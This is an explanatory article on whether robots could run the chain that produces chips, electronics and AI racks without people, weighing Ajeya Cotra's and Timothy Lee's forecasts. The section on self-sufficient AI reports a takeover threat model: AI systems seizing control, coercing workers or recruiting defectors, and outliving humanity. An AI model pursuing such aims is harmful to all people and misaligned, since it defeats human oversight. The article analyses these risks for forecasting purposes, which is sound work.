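# Whether and when robots could make electronics and complex machines without people

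## How chips, electronics and the machines that make them are produced

Electronics manufacturing turns minerals into working devices through a long chain of separate industries. Mines and chemical plants supply pure materials, chip factories build circuits on them, and assembly plants join the chips to circuit boards, cables, power supplies and cooling parts. A second chain makes the machines that the first one uses, from crystal furnaces to the optical equipment that prints circuits. Machines do almost everything at some points in these chains, but skilled people still work by hand at others. Whether and when robots could take over the remaining work matters to manufacturers who cannot find enough trained staff. It also matters to people who study the future of artificial intelligence, because AI systems run on hardware these industries make and could not last long without those industries.

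NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, sells racks that illustrate most of the production chain. Each rack is a tall cabinet in which 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation) work as a single computer. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the GB300 version has one and a half million parts, weighs two tons and costs 4 million dollars, speaking at the opening of a Texas plant that makes circuit boards for it (NVIDIA, *Built in Fort Worth*). The next model, Vera Rubin, has suppliers in more than 350 factories across 30 countries, according to NVIDIA (2026).

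### From quartz to wafer

The silicon in a chip starts as quartz or quartzite sand, which is mostly silicon dioxide. An electric arc furnace heats the sand with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon about 98% pure. According to MKS's *Silicon Wafer Production*, a guide from a supplier of chip-making equipment, only 5 to 10% of this furnace silicon is purified further for electronics. The rest has other uses, and Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, lists makers of aluminium alloys and the chemical industry as the main American buyers of silicon metal.

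Impurities of two per cent would ruin any chip, and solids are hard to purify, so the next plant converts the silicon into a compound it can distil. A mill grinds the silicon to powder, which reacts with hydrogen chloride at about 300°C to form a gas, trichlorosilane. Repeated distillation reduces the main impurities to a few parts per billion. The plant then reverses the reaction by passing trichlorosilane and hydrogen over electrically heated rods, where pure silicon grows. WACKER, a German producer, describes the energy demand of this last step as exceptionally high.

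The silicon that grows on the rods consists of many small crystals, but a chip needs a single large one. A machine called a crystal puller melts the silicon in a crucible, dips in a seed crystal about 5 millimetres thick, and draws it upwards at a few centimetres an hour while the crystal and crucible rotate. The pulling speed sets the crystal's diameter. Saws cut the resulting cylinder into slices, and grinding, etching and polishing give each slice a flat, mirror-like face. The finished slices are called wafers, and in most modern factories they are 300 millimetres across. The crucible is made of fused quartz far purer than ordinary sand, so it needs its own supply line. Two companies produced such quartz in the United States in 2025, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, according to USGS's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026).

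### Inside the fab

A fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, builds circuits in layers, repeating roughly the same steps for each. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive material called resist. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern from a mask onto the resist, a developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film this uncovers. At other stages, an implanter shoots boron, phosphorus or arsenic atoms into the bare silicon to change how it conducts. Machines then strip the remaining resist and clean the wafer, and instruments check the new layer's thickness and its alignment with the layer beneath. The finest layers on leading-edge chips need an EUV scanner, a lithography machine that prints with extreme ultraviolet light and is among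 the most complicated machines anyone builds.

The number of steps depends on the chip and on who is counting. Kiel University's *Process Integration*, a textbook chapter, puts even the simplest process, with five patterned layers, at about 100 steps, and a typical chip goes through the cycle more than 20 times. *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025) transcribes a film Huang showed that year, which gives hundreds of steps for NVIDIA's Blackwell chip. ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* gives thousands of steps, and more than three months from design to production. ASML, which makes the EUV scanners, presumably counts every wash and measurement.

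Nearly every decision in a fab depends on yield, the share of chips (or, later in production, assembled units) that work. The smallest imperfection can make a die, a single chip before packaging, unusable (Cafiero, 2025, *Chip fabrication*). Dust used to be a leading cause. Sealed wafer boxes and enclosed machines have reduced losses from dust, and since the 1990s most losses have come from process variation and the tools themselves, according to the encyclopedia article *Semiconductor device fabrication*.

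Small failure rates at each step compound into large losses. Suppose a chip has to survive *n* steps, and each step leaves it intact with probability *p*, independently of the others. The yield is then *p* to the power *n*. With 1,000 steps and *p* at 99.9%, about 37% of the chips work. At 99.99% the figure is about 90%, and at 99.999% it is 99%. Real faults are not independent, and some steps matter more than others, but a success rate of 95%, respectable for a robot in a laboratory, would still be far too low for an operation that every wafer goes through many times. Larger chips are also more likely to contain a fatal defect. If such defects fall at random, on average *D* of them per square centimetre, a die of area *A* escapes them all with probability *e*^(−*AD*). At one defect per ten square centimetres, a die of one square centimetre has a 90% chance of escaping them, while a die of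 eight square centimetres, about the size of a large AI chip, has a 45% chance.

Losses grow the longer a fault goes unnoticed. No later step can repair a bad layer once others cover it, and a bad wafer costs as much to process as a good one, so sales of working chips have to cover both. If a deposition machine drifts in the second week and nobody notices until the electrical test at the end, the fab spends the following months finishing scrap, and every wafer that went through the machine in the meantime may have the same fault. This is why fabs take so many measurements between steps. They also have reason to be wary of changing anything that works, including who or what services the machines.

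### From chip to rack

After the last layer, the factory tests the dies, cuts the wafer apart and sends only the good dies to packaging, which joins them to memory and to the contacts that carry power and signals. In the Blackwell film, 32 dies and 128 stacks of memory go onto one silicon base wafer, enough for sixteen packages with two dies and eight stacks each. Testing before packaging saves more than it costs. If each of a package's ten parts had a 95% chance of being good and nobody had tested them, only 60% of the packages would work, and nearly every failed package would waste good parts. The finished packages then spend several hours in ovens at 125°C, so that weak ones fail before anyone builds them into something more expensive.

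The work then passes to electronics firms such as Foxconn, also known as Hon Hai, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles many of the world's AI servers. Its robots work around the clock to place more than 10,000 components on each circuit board. Other factories supply copper cooling blocks and network cards. The boards, cooling blocks and cards go into trays, which slide into a rack. The rack's backplane, called the "spine", holds 5,000 copper cables totaling two miles in length. In the film, skilled technicians assemble the rack. Engineers call this kind of work system integration, which means assembling, connecting, aligning and testing parts until they work as one machine.

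It is also where the product has changed most since. A reporter for Fast Company Middle East compared an older tray, a tangle of cables, with its Vera Rubin successor, which has only two cables. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of his March keynote, Huang said that installation had fallen from two days to two hours. Later that year a Taiwanese news story, UDN's *輝達Vera Rubin NVL72量產機櫃亮相 鴻海組裝、出貨微軟100%自動生產*, reported NVIDIA's statement that robot arms now do all the assembly of a compute tray and finish one every minute. A rack takes 18 compute trays, so one line could make enough for a rack in 18 minutes. UDN describes the whole production line as fully automated, but NVIDIA's statement is only about the tray. The spine still holds thousands of cables, but NVIDIA has it delivered as up to four cartridges, assembled and tested beforehand, so the wiring is now done in another factory.

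Nearly every machine used to make chips and electronics, from the crystal puller to the robot that places components, contains chips itself, along with motors, valves and sensors. People have to assemble and adjust these machines, which are usually made in far smaller numbers than phones or servers.

### Kinds of automation

People use the word "robot" for very different machines. These machines differ in their bodies and in how they get their instructions, and the two kinds of difference are easy to confuse.

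Fixed machinery does one operation, which its designers built into it. Examples include the etching chamber and the hoists that run on ceiling rails in modern fabs and carry boxes of wafers between machines. Such equipment is fast and very repeatable, but it is economical only when volumes are large and the product stays the same for a while. A programmed arm is more adaptable. It repeats a path that an engineer has written, and a new product needs a new program and often a new gripper. *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, a trade-press survey from Semiconductor Engineering, reports that fabs have used stationary robots to handle wafers for years. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are a variant that people can safely work next to. Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines, has put one into a customer's fab to help with maintenance, though cobots generally still need a person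 to direct them.

Mobile robots, which move on wheels or legs, suit older fabs, where ceilings are too low for hoists. The Taiwanese chip maker UMC has tried them on inspection rounds. A robot that can move around a fab and read gauges may still be unable to turn a screw.

In learned control, engineers train software on examples or let it practise by trial and error, and the software then works out the robot's movements from what its cameras and sensors pick up. It can drive an ordinary factory arm as well as a walking machine. It is attractive because it copes with variation, such as a cable that never lies in quite the same place. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) reported in October that NVIDIA and Foxconn had tried trained robots on the assembly of GB300 trays. The trial used trays that NVIDIA uses for testing. According to ServerNews'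 *«Машины, которые делают машины»*, a Russian report on the same work, the designs of these trays change quickly and the numbers are fairly small, so a rigid line made to fixed specifications would not be worth building.

A humanoid robot has arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or wheels. Factories, tools and door handles already fit people, so one humanoid design could in principle take over many jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. A cheaper special-purpose machine may still be better, depending on the job, and such machines took over most jobs in chip fabs decades ago.

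### Four questions that are easy to confuse

News about automation tends to answer one question and leave readers with the impression that it has answered another. At least four are in play:

1. Can a machine do a given task?
2. Can a whole factory run without people?
3. Can the whole supply chain run without people, from the mine to the finished rack?
4. Would removing the people raise output?

Placing components on circuit boards is about as automated as any task in electronics. Yet the Fort Worth plant, which makes boards, had created over 500 jobs when it opened and planned for 1,000 by the end of the year. Not all of these people work beside the line, and NVIDIA gives no breakdown, but a plant can clearly automate its central task and keep hiring. A lights-out factory, which runs with nobody on the floor, must also automate the handling of jammed feeders, unusual deliveries and machines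 that will not restart. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate, partly about this gap, between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics. Lee pointed out that if a robot does 99% of a job, someone still has to be there for the remaining 1%. On a line with 10,000 operations a day, a person would have to help 100 times a day.

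A factory without workers would still buy from factories that have them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked how anyone could separate the industries that serve AI from the rest of the economy, given that thousands of components are involved and there is little incentive to automate many of the companies that make them. The silicon furnaces are an example, since most of their output goes to other industries. The chip supply chain has no clear boundary within which automation could be complete.

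Lee doubted that fabs would run dramatically faster if robots replaced the people. An etching step takes as long as the chemistry takes, whoever services the machine. Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from being able to build and staff more fabs, with demand for AI chips already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. So automation may save wages without raising output, or it may raise output by easing a shortage of skilled people. Output can also rise without automation. When NVIDIA removed the cables from its trays, installation became many times faster, whether a person or a robot did it.

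### Self-sufficient AI, adequacy, parity and supremacy

The most demanding version of the supply-chain question comes from research on AI risk. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" to replace "artificial general intelligence", which she finds too vague to forecast. It means AI systems together with the factories, mines, power plants and robots they would need to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. This includes everything described above, plus the power grid, the buildings and the repair of whatever wears out. An AI that could run a power station but had no robots there would not qualify, and Cotra considers this dependence on real deployment an advantage of the definition. She is interested in self-sufficiency because she is asking whether AI could take over the world, and a system that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient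 would also destroy itself.

The definition is all or nothing, but Cotra allows for weaker versions based on how many people a given population of AI systems still needs, and whether those people must be experts or could follow instructions through an earpiece. She guesses that the number is currently in the tens of millions, though nobody seems to have counted.

In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she described three thresholds between total dependence and total independence. Each compares a sector's current output with what would remain if either the people or the machines vanished. Here *Q* is the output with both, *M* is what the machines would produce alone, and *H* is what the people would produce alone.

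- Adequacy: *M* is greater than zero. Machines alone produce something, however slowly and badly.
- Parity: *M* is greater than *H*. Losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: *M* is greater than *Q*. Removing the people raises output.

In farming, machines contribute greatly to production but cannot do it alone. Cotra reckons that yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery, so if *Q* is 100, *H* is below 10. By that measure, machines account for nearly all modern food production. But if people could do no farm work, output would be nil, so *M* is zero and agriculture has not reached even adequacy. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each multiply what the other can do. Chess is at the other extreme, because a human partner can no longer help a computer.

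We therefore can't judge adequacy from a factory manager's statement that robots do 95% of the work. The figure is the share of tasks robots do in a plant where people are still present, and a single task they don't do can be enough to bring *M* to zero.

Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers the entire stack of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants. In production, adequacy is a slightly lower bar than self-sufficiency. An unattended chain that makes 1,000 processors a year while 5,000 wear out is adequate because its output is above zero, but its stock of working machines shrinks. It becomes self-sufficient only if the decline levels off at a size that it can maintain and then grow from. Adequacy would also be hard to detect. Cotra argues that nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could only just manage it. This applies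 with more force to a fab, because its owner would have to send everyone home and put months of wafers at risk to find out whether it could run without them.

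## The view that robots could run the whole chain within about ten years

In her January post, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is "more likely than not within ten". She explained that this would mean that if a plague killed everyone in the first quarter of 2036, AI systems could probably go on living, growing and evolving for centuries. She expected many people who think artificial general intelligence has already arrived to find that crazy.

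### Cotra's dates

In April she added forecasts for adequacy, parity and supremacy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, quoted her medians for the two parity thresholds in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Each median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The other research dates below come from her post in Planned Obsolescence, and the last row is from January.

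| Threshold | Cotra's date |
|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | within a couple of years, so by about 2028 |
| AI research parity | early 2030 |
| AI research supremacy | within a year of research parity |
| AI production parity | mid-2032 |
| Self-sufficient AI | more likely than not by early 2036 |

The production date depends on how parity is defined. If parity meant comparing the loss of all the people with the loss of every machine, it would arrive at the same time as adequacy, because people with no machines would make no chips. Greenblatt instead compares the loss of all the people with a return to the AI of 2020. On his reading, AI systems and robots alone would have to outproduce an industry of people with ordinary factory equipment. That is well beyond bare self-sufficiency, so anyone who gives it even odds by mid-2032 should give self-sufficiency at least even odds by then. In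 the debate with Lee, however, Cotra described her self-sufficiency forecast as a 50% chance within ten years. The two figures are a few years apart, so it is probably best to treat both as rough. Greenblatt's own medians are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for production (including the ability to win wars), and he admitted that they had moved noticeably within a week.

Cotra's two parity medians are about two and a half years apart. The wait she expects may be shorter, because Greenblatt points out that subtracting one median from another overstates the typical gap when each stage has some chance of taking very long. If these dates are right, most of the physical work of automating mines, fabs and power plants would have to happen during the automation of research or very soon after it.

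Cotra nevertheless calls full self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone". AI systems could take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical work, which they might obtain by manipulation or force. In the debate with Lee, she argued that it matters a great deal whether such systems would need a million people or a thousand. If they needed only thousands or hundreds, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. She therefore thinks weaker milestones will matter more for policy, and she does not offer ten years as the time available to prepare.

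### The argument in steps

Her case runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems automate AI research before they can run factories.
2. The systems that result learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data.
3. Those skills are what robots mainly lack, because their "brains" hold them back more than their bodies.
4. General-purpose robots take on the long tail of odd jobs for which nobody would build a special machine.
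5. Demand for chips pays for the robots, and the industry adopts them with little delay.

In April she wrote that production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and making enough actuators, the motors and other parts that machines use to move things.

If the argument needed all five steps, and each were equally likely given the ones before it, each would need a probability of about 87% for the whole to reach 50%. The argument is somewhat stronger than this calculation suggests. In the debate, Cotra said she expects companies to automate physical and software work in parallel, as they are already trying to do, so progress on robots would not depend on automating researchers first. She also considers it possible that superintelligent systems will invent tiny self-replicating machines that make robots unnecessary.

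### Automating AI research

This step has the best evidence. METR, where Cotra works, examined internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra responding that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

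AI can speed up research but is still far from doing it alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's researchers remain in control and use the models largely as assistants. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

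Cotra's research dates may even be too late. In March 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts she had made in January already felt much too conservative. After the METR report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. One of its members, Eli Lifland, had previously expected it around 2030, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. This evidence is all about software. It makes an early start more likely but is little help in estimating how long the physical steps will take.

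### Learning from less data

Cotra expects automated research to produce systems that need orders of magnitude less data to learn a new skill than today's do. The skills she lists include operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and semiconductor manufacturing. She reasons that at parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on better AI instead of thousands. This is an extrapolation, and she offers no trend line for it. She also wrote in her January post that AI agents are still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

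In the debate she described how such a system might handle an unfamiliar job in a fab. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. It might also have trained on what experienced workers know, which is her other answer to the problem of tacit knowledge. But trial and error is efficient only where mistakes show up quickly. Greenblatt found that AI systems could complete months' worth of software work when a program could easily check the result, because they could keep testing and fixing. Where results were harder to check or the goal was less clear, poor judgement held them back. Learning this way would be hard in a fab, where a fault can go unnoticed for months.

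Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, makes a related objection in Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* In Cotra's summary, systems such as self-driving cars have to operate in real conditions to fail and learn from their failures, which takes time, and people may not want to be the ones they are tested on. The owner of a working fab would be especially reluctant. If a robot could learn from a hundredth as many failures, the wait would be far shorter for common faults. It would shrink much less for a fault that turns up once a year, because even a very fast learner has to see the fault or be able to work it out from something else. Simulation and experience shared between factories would help, but how much is an open question.

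### Brains or bodies

Cotra observed in the debate that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but that the robots are not very useful. She leans towards blaming their limited cognitive abilities, as she does for the slow arrival of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software would make existing designs useful almost at once, and the remaining problem would be making enough of them.

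The comparison with cars only partly supports her view. People were already driving cars every day when engineers set out to automate them, so the hardware was known to work with a good driver. Humanoids have no such record. A fair test would be to have a skilled technician operate one remotely and see which fab tasks were still impossible, since better software alone would not fix those. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work and that customers buy them largely for research or marketing. Either poor software or poor hardware would produce that market, so sales figures can't settle whether the hardware is good enough.

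Cotra acknowledged that robots' thumbs may lack dexterity and their hands may lack touch, and called this an unresolved debate within robotics. Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues, as she understood him, that engineers lack the sensors to record the signals behind human dexterity. If so, a robot's brain and body can't be treated as separate problems, because software can't learn from touch that no sensor has measured. The usual reply is that robots may not need humanlike touch. Self-driving cars make up for weaker vision with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared.

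If hands do turn out to be the constraint, Cotra's dates for AI research would stand, but her production dates would slip, because a software update could not fix the robots already built. Somebody would have to design a better hand, show that it survives years of work and then manufacture it in very large numbers. How long that takes depends on whether anyone could build a great hand today for $100 million, a question Cotra herself raised. If so, the problem is mostly cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, it is a research problem. Automated researchers might solve it faster, but they would still have to wait for prototypes to wear out.

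Lee thought that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with bad hands, perhaps after someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. But if the robots could not do even one essential task, they would still fall short of adequacy. The more likely result would then be one of Cotra's weaker milestones, in which AI systems make the decisions and people do the manual work on their instructions. Most of her worries about takeover would still apply in that case, but her ten-year date for doing without people would be wrong.

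Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would also need millions of good robot bodies. If manufacturers built 10,000 robots in 2026, about the rate she mentioned, and doubled output every year, they would have built about 1.3 million by the end of 2032 and 10 million by the end of 2035, including any that had since broken down. On those assumptions, having millions of robots within ten years looks feasible, but mid-2032 looks tight. Epoch AI warns against reading too much into present growth, because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. It also notes that humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, even though nobody has yet invested much in automated production lines for humanoids.

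### General-purpose robots and the long tail

A chain that starts in a quartz mine involves far too many different tasks for engineers to automate one at a time. Cotra expects "a heavy dose of general-purpose robotics" to handle them. She bases this on the history of intellectual work. Programmers automated arithmetic, chess and some kinds of search with a separate method for each. Then systems trained on a very broad range of material became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. Physical work has also gone through a specialised stage, from the machines of the eighteenth century to the self-driving car, which handles a wide range of situations but can only drive.

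The analogy is reasonable, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Cotra pointed to a 2025 advance by Google DeepMind, whose robots could handle slight disturbances in their surroundings, and to the growing use of imitation learning (copying recorded demonstrations) and trial-and-error training on physical tasks. Repairing an unfamiliar pump is much harder than coping with a nudged object. Language models could also learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written, whereas there is no comparable record of the forces and touches involved in maintaining an etching machine. Cotra said that if general-purpose robotics stagnated completely over the next few years, she would push back her dates for the robot route.

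This step matters because it is also Cotra's answer to Collier's objection that many obscure suppliers have little reason to automate. If the robot that services a fab can also tend a silicon furnace, the furnace's owner only has to buy one. If every plant needs its own engineering project, money from AI chips may never pay for automating the furnace. Specialised machines could still greatly reduce the number of people the chain depends on, and Cotra accepts that much of the reduction may come from them. She also accepts that the last part of it might require humanoids or something more exotic.

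### Who would pay

Cotra's economic argument starts from the strain on TSMC, which she does not think is expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two. Even companies that design their own AI processors, such as Google, are still limited by fabrication. Collier added that attempts to bring chip production back to the United States keep running into a shortage of workers and of the right training. Anyone who supplied robots that could staff a fab could expect to be paid well.

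The demand is real, and Lee agreed that extra fabs would be profitable and that people will try to automate the tasks that hold up chip production. He was less sure that physical labour is what limits new fabs. If the limit is the expertise of Taiwanese specialists, dexterous robots without that expertise would not help much.

The incentive also weakens as automation advances. Replacing the first nine-tenths of a fab's staff saves about nine times as much in wages as replacing the last tenth, who will probably be doing the jobs that are hardest to automate. Demand for chips is therefore a good reason to expect fabs with far fewer people per wafer, but less reason to expect fabs with none, at least until robots are so good that keeping a few people costs more than it is worth.

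Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology works. The industry sells little directly to consumers, faces light regulation and likes new technology, and by then it would already have automated heavily with earlier systems. That describes AI companies well, but chip makers have good reasons to avoid changing a working process. Cotra suggests that if suppliers are slow, AI companies could take over those parts of the chain. A company that had to build its own fab first would probably need most of those two years before it could process a wafer. Cotra calls the length of the delay an open research problem.

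### Other reasons to expect it soon

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, is closer to Lee than to Cotra in expecting robots and physical automation to be the critical bottleneck, but he thinks industry could overcome it quickly. According to the AI Prophecy Index, an AI-assisted ledger of forecasts, he estimates that the world's car-making capacity, if converted, could turn out about a billion humanoid robots a year. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so the capacity that now makes one vehicle would have to make about eleven robots. That is not absurd by weight, but a robot hand needs small, precise parts that car plants don't make. No car maker has converted a meaningful part of its capacity, according to the ledger, which cites a forecast of about 50,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2026. Shulman's estimate of how many robots the world could make is not evidence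 about whether they could maintain an EUV scanner.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a route in which AI systems first direct human workers, and factories run entirely by robots come later. Some workers are much more productive than others, so AI direction could raise output before robots are ready to replace people. Early robots would not have to do the hardest jobs, because people would help build the industry that later replaces them. However, output could grow quickly for years in the first stage without bringing the chain any closer to running without people, so that growth would be poor evidence that the second stage was near.

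Greenblatt allows for the reverse of Cotra's order. When asked about his dates in the comments on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he replied that an automated industrial base needs a great many robots but not AI that beats the best human experts. If AI improves slowly, robots and factories could therefore accumulate first, run by systems no cleverer than a capable person. If it improves quickly, AI that beats those experts comes before the robots. He added that his views on this industrial growth were unstable because few people have analysed it seriously.

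## The view that people will be needed for decades

Timothy Lee thinks Cotra's ten-year date is far too early. In their debate, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, a median arrival time of 50 years, and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. He said it was hard to put a number on it, so these estimates are rough.

His reasons come mostly from reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, where machines that already worked took much longer to spread than he had expected. According to Cotra's account of one of his tweets, he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. But he doubts that there will be enough good robot bodies for it to control.

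### From a working robot to a useful fleet

Lee's main example is Starship, an Estonian company whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. About six years before the debate, he went to see them at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough in hardware. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why, but he suspected a mixture of the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the cost of the people who maintain them, and thin margins.

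Newer figures support him only in part. According to Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza*, Starship's fleet grew from 127 robots in 2018 to 2,414 in 2025, doubling about every 20 months. A co-founder says a delivery now costs significantly less than paying a person to make it. The company also reports that it has cut human interventions per kilometre by seven-eighths. But the distance its robots covered rose from 116,000 to 5.2 million kilometres a year, so if the cut covers the same years, people stepped in five to six times as often in 2025 as in 2018. That figure leaves out unpaid help from passers-by. In Finland, a director of Starship's supermarket partner has had to ask people to stop lifting robots out of snowdrifts, in case they hurt themselves.

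A robot can also do its job well and still lack a good market. King's *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (2026) reports that Starship is leaving American campuses, of which it served more than 60, and moving 1,200 robots to cities. The company's announcement (Starship Technologies, 2026) describes a shift towards grocery chains and hot food. Serve Robotics, an American rival that dates from a project begun in 2017, has 2,000 robots but is still unprofitable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). It expects revenue of $26 million this year, or about $13,000 per robot. Glendale, a city next to Los Angeles, has imposed a moratorium on such robots, and Chicago has banned their expansion. A chip factory has no pedestrians, and its product is far more valuable than a delivered meal,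 so we can infer little from these obstacles about how quickly robots could enter one.

Self-driving cars are a more serious precedent. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in a predecessor of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi service, in 2012. By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars. It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. A usable product took decades to arrive, as Lee's argument would suggest, but if the plan succeeds, the fleet will grow fivefold in little more than a year.

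Lee allows for fast growth at that stage. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Going from 1,000 robots to 100 million takes about 17 doublings, so the number would have to double every 7 to 14 months, which is faster than Starship has managed. Subtracting those 10 to 20 years from the 50-year median puts the prototype roughly 30 to 40 years away. Lee and Cotra therefore differ mostly over how soon there will be a robot worth mass-producing.

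### Breakdowns and repair

Lee holds such a robot to the standard of the human body, which can work for 10, 20 or 30 years. He contrasts this with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. Costs usually fall predictably as production grows, but Lee sees no such regularity in repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not pay for itself, however cheaply a factory could build it.

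Suppose a robot works *T* hours between breakdowns, and each breakdown takes *R* hours of labour to fix, including the labour that goes into spare parts. Upkeep takes *R* hours for every *T* hours of work. A robot that runs around the clock and fails once a week has a *T* of 168. If *R* is 17, upkeep takes about a tenth of the fleet's working time, which a rich customer could tolerate. If *R* is 168, the robots can do nothing except repair one another. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of robots, but total upkeep is far greater for ten million than for a thousand. Lee conceded that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could manage with humanoids that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. Early fleets would probably need human mechanics as well, because replacing a worn motor takes dexterity that robots lack.

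Current humanoids are a long way from working a full shift. Understanding AI (2026), Lee's newsletter, describes the G1, a popular and fairly cheap model from the Chinese company Unitree. A year or two ago, it could carry a small box for about five minutes before it overheated and had to rest for 30 to 60 minutes. Operators now get 5 to 15 minutes of work for 10 minutes of rest. The share of time it can work has risen from about 10% to between 33% and 60%, which is quick progress on the kind of problem Lee worries about.

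Other faults take longer to find. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, had robots in the field that began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and after thousands of steps, crouching began to pull a cable loose. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in. A company can find rare faults sooner by running more robots at once, and it can speed up some kinds of wear in a test rig, but it still has to wait to learn how five years of real work affects a robot's hand.

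Repair is also why Lee gives some weight to "never". A cut finger heals, and nobody knows how to manufacture anything similar from steel and plastic. He also pointed out that engineers are nowhere near building an aircraft that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird, even though aircraft outdo birds in many other ways. But he thinks enough clever AI would probably find a way, though it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

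### The last one per cent

Even a good humanoid has to compete with cheaper machines. Lee argued that for most tasks, a simpler and more durable robot can already do 90% of the work if a person carries the parts to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job this way, hire someone for the rest, and expand the setup.

Suppose one worker looks after 100 machines and earns $40,000 a year, which Forethought says is about what American manual labourers earn. Each machine accounts for $400 of the wage, so it is rarely worth redesigning one to run without help. A humanoid robot that could do the worker's whole job would save the full $40,000, but one that could do only nine-tenths of it might save almost nothing, because somebody would still have to be there to do the rest.

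A Waymo car, for example, can't drive away if a passenger leaves a door open. Euronews (2026) reports that Waymo is running a trial in Atlanta in which drivers for DoorDash, a food-delivery company, are alerted to close the door. In Los Angeles, gig workers have earned up to $24 for closing one, and towing a stranded car can pay up to $80, according to Fortune (2026). Brooks notes that Waymo also employs customer agents and remote staff who can give instructions to a car that can't resolve a situation on its own. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds the depot workers who vacuum the cars and plug them in. But Waymo expects its future cars to have automated doors. With enough cars on the road, installing motors is cheaper than paying people to close doors, so the last 1% can shrink when production is large enough to justify the engineering.

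People are harder to replace where the work is scattered. Lee's examples were mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. If a robot at a mine in Chile needs help, someone has to be at that mine. A worker who is idle there can't fill in somewhere else, so 1% of the work can require far more than 1% of the people.

The number of people needed depends more on the number of sites than on the amount of work. If, for illustration, the chain and everything that supplies it had 200,000 sites, and each needed one person on hand at all hours, the total would be over 800,000, because covering a 168-hour week in 40-hour shifts takes about four people. If each site needed three people with different skills at all hours, the total would be about 2.5 million. Providing their food, housing and medical care would take more people.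 Growth would raise the number further, as it did with Starship's interventions.

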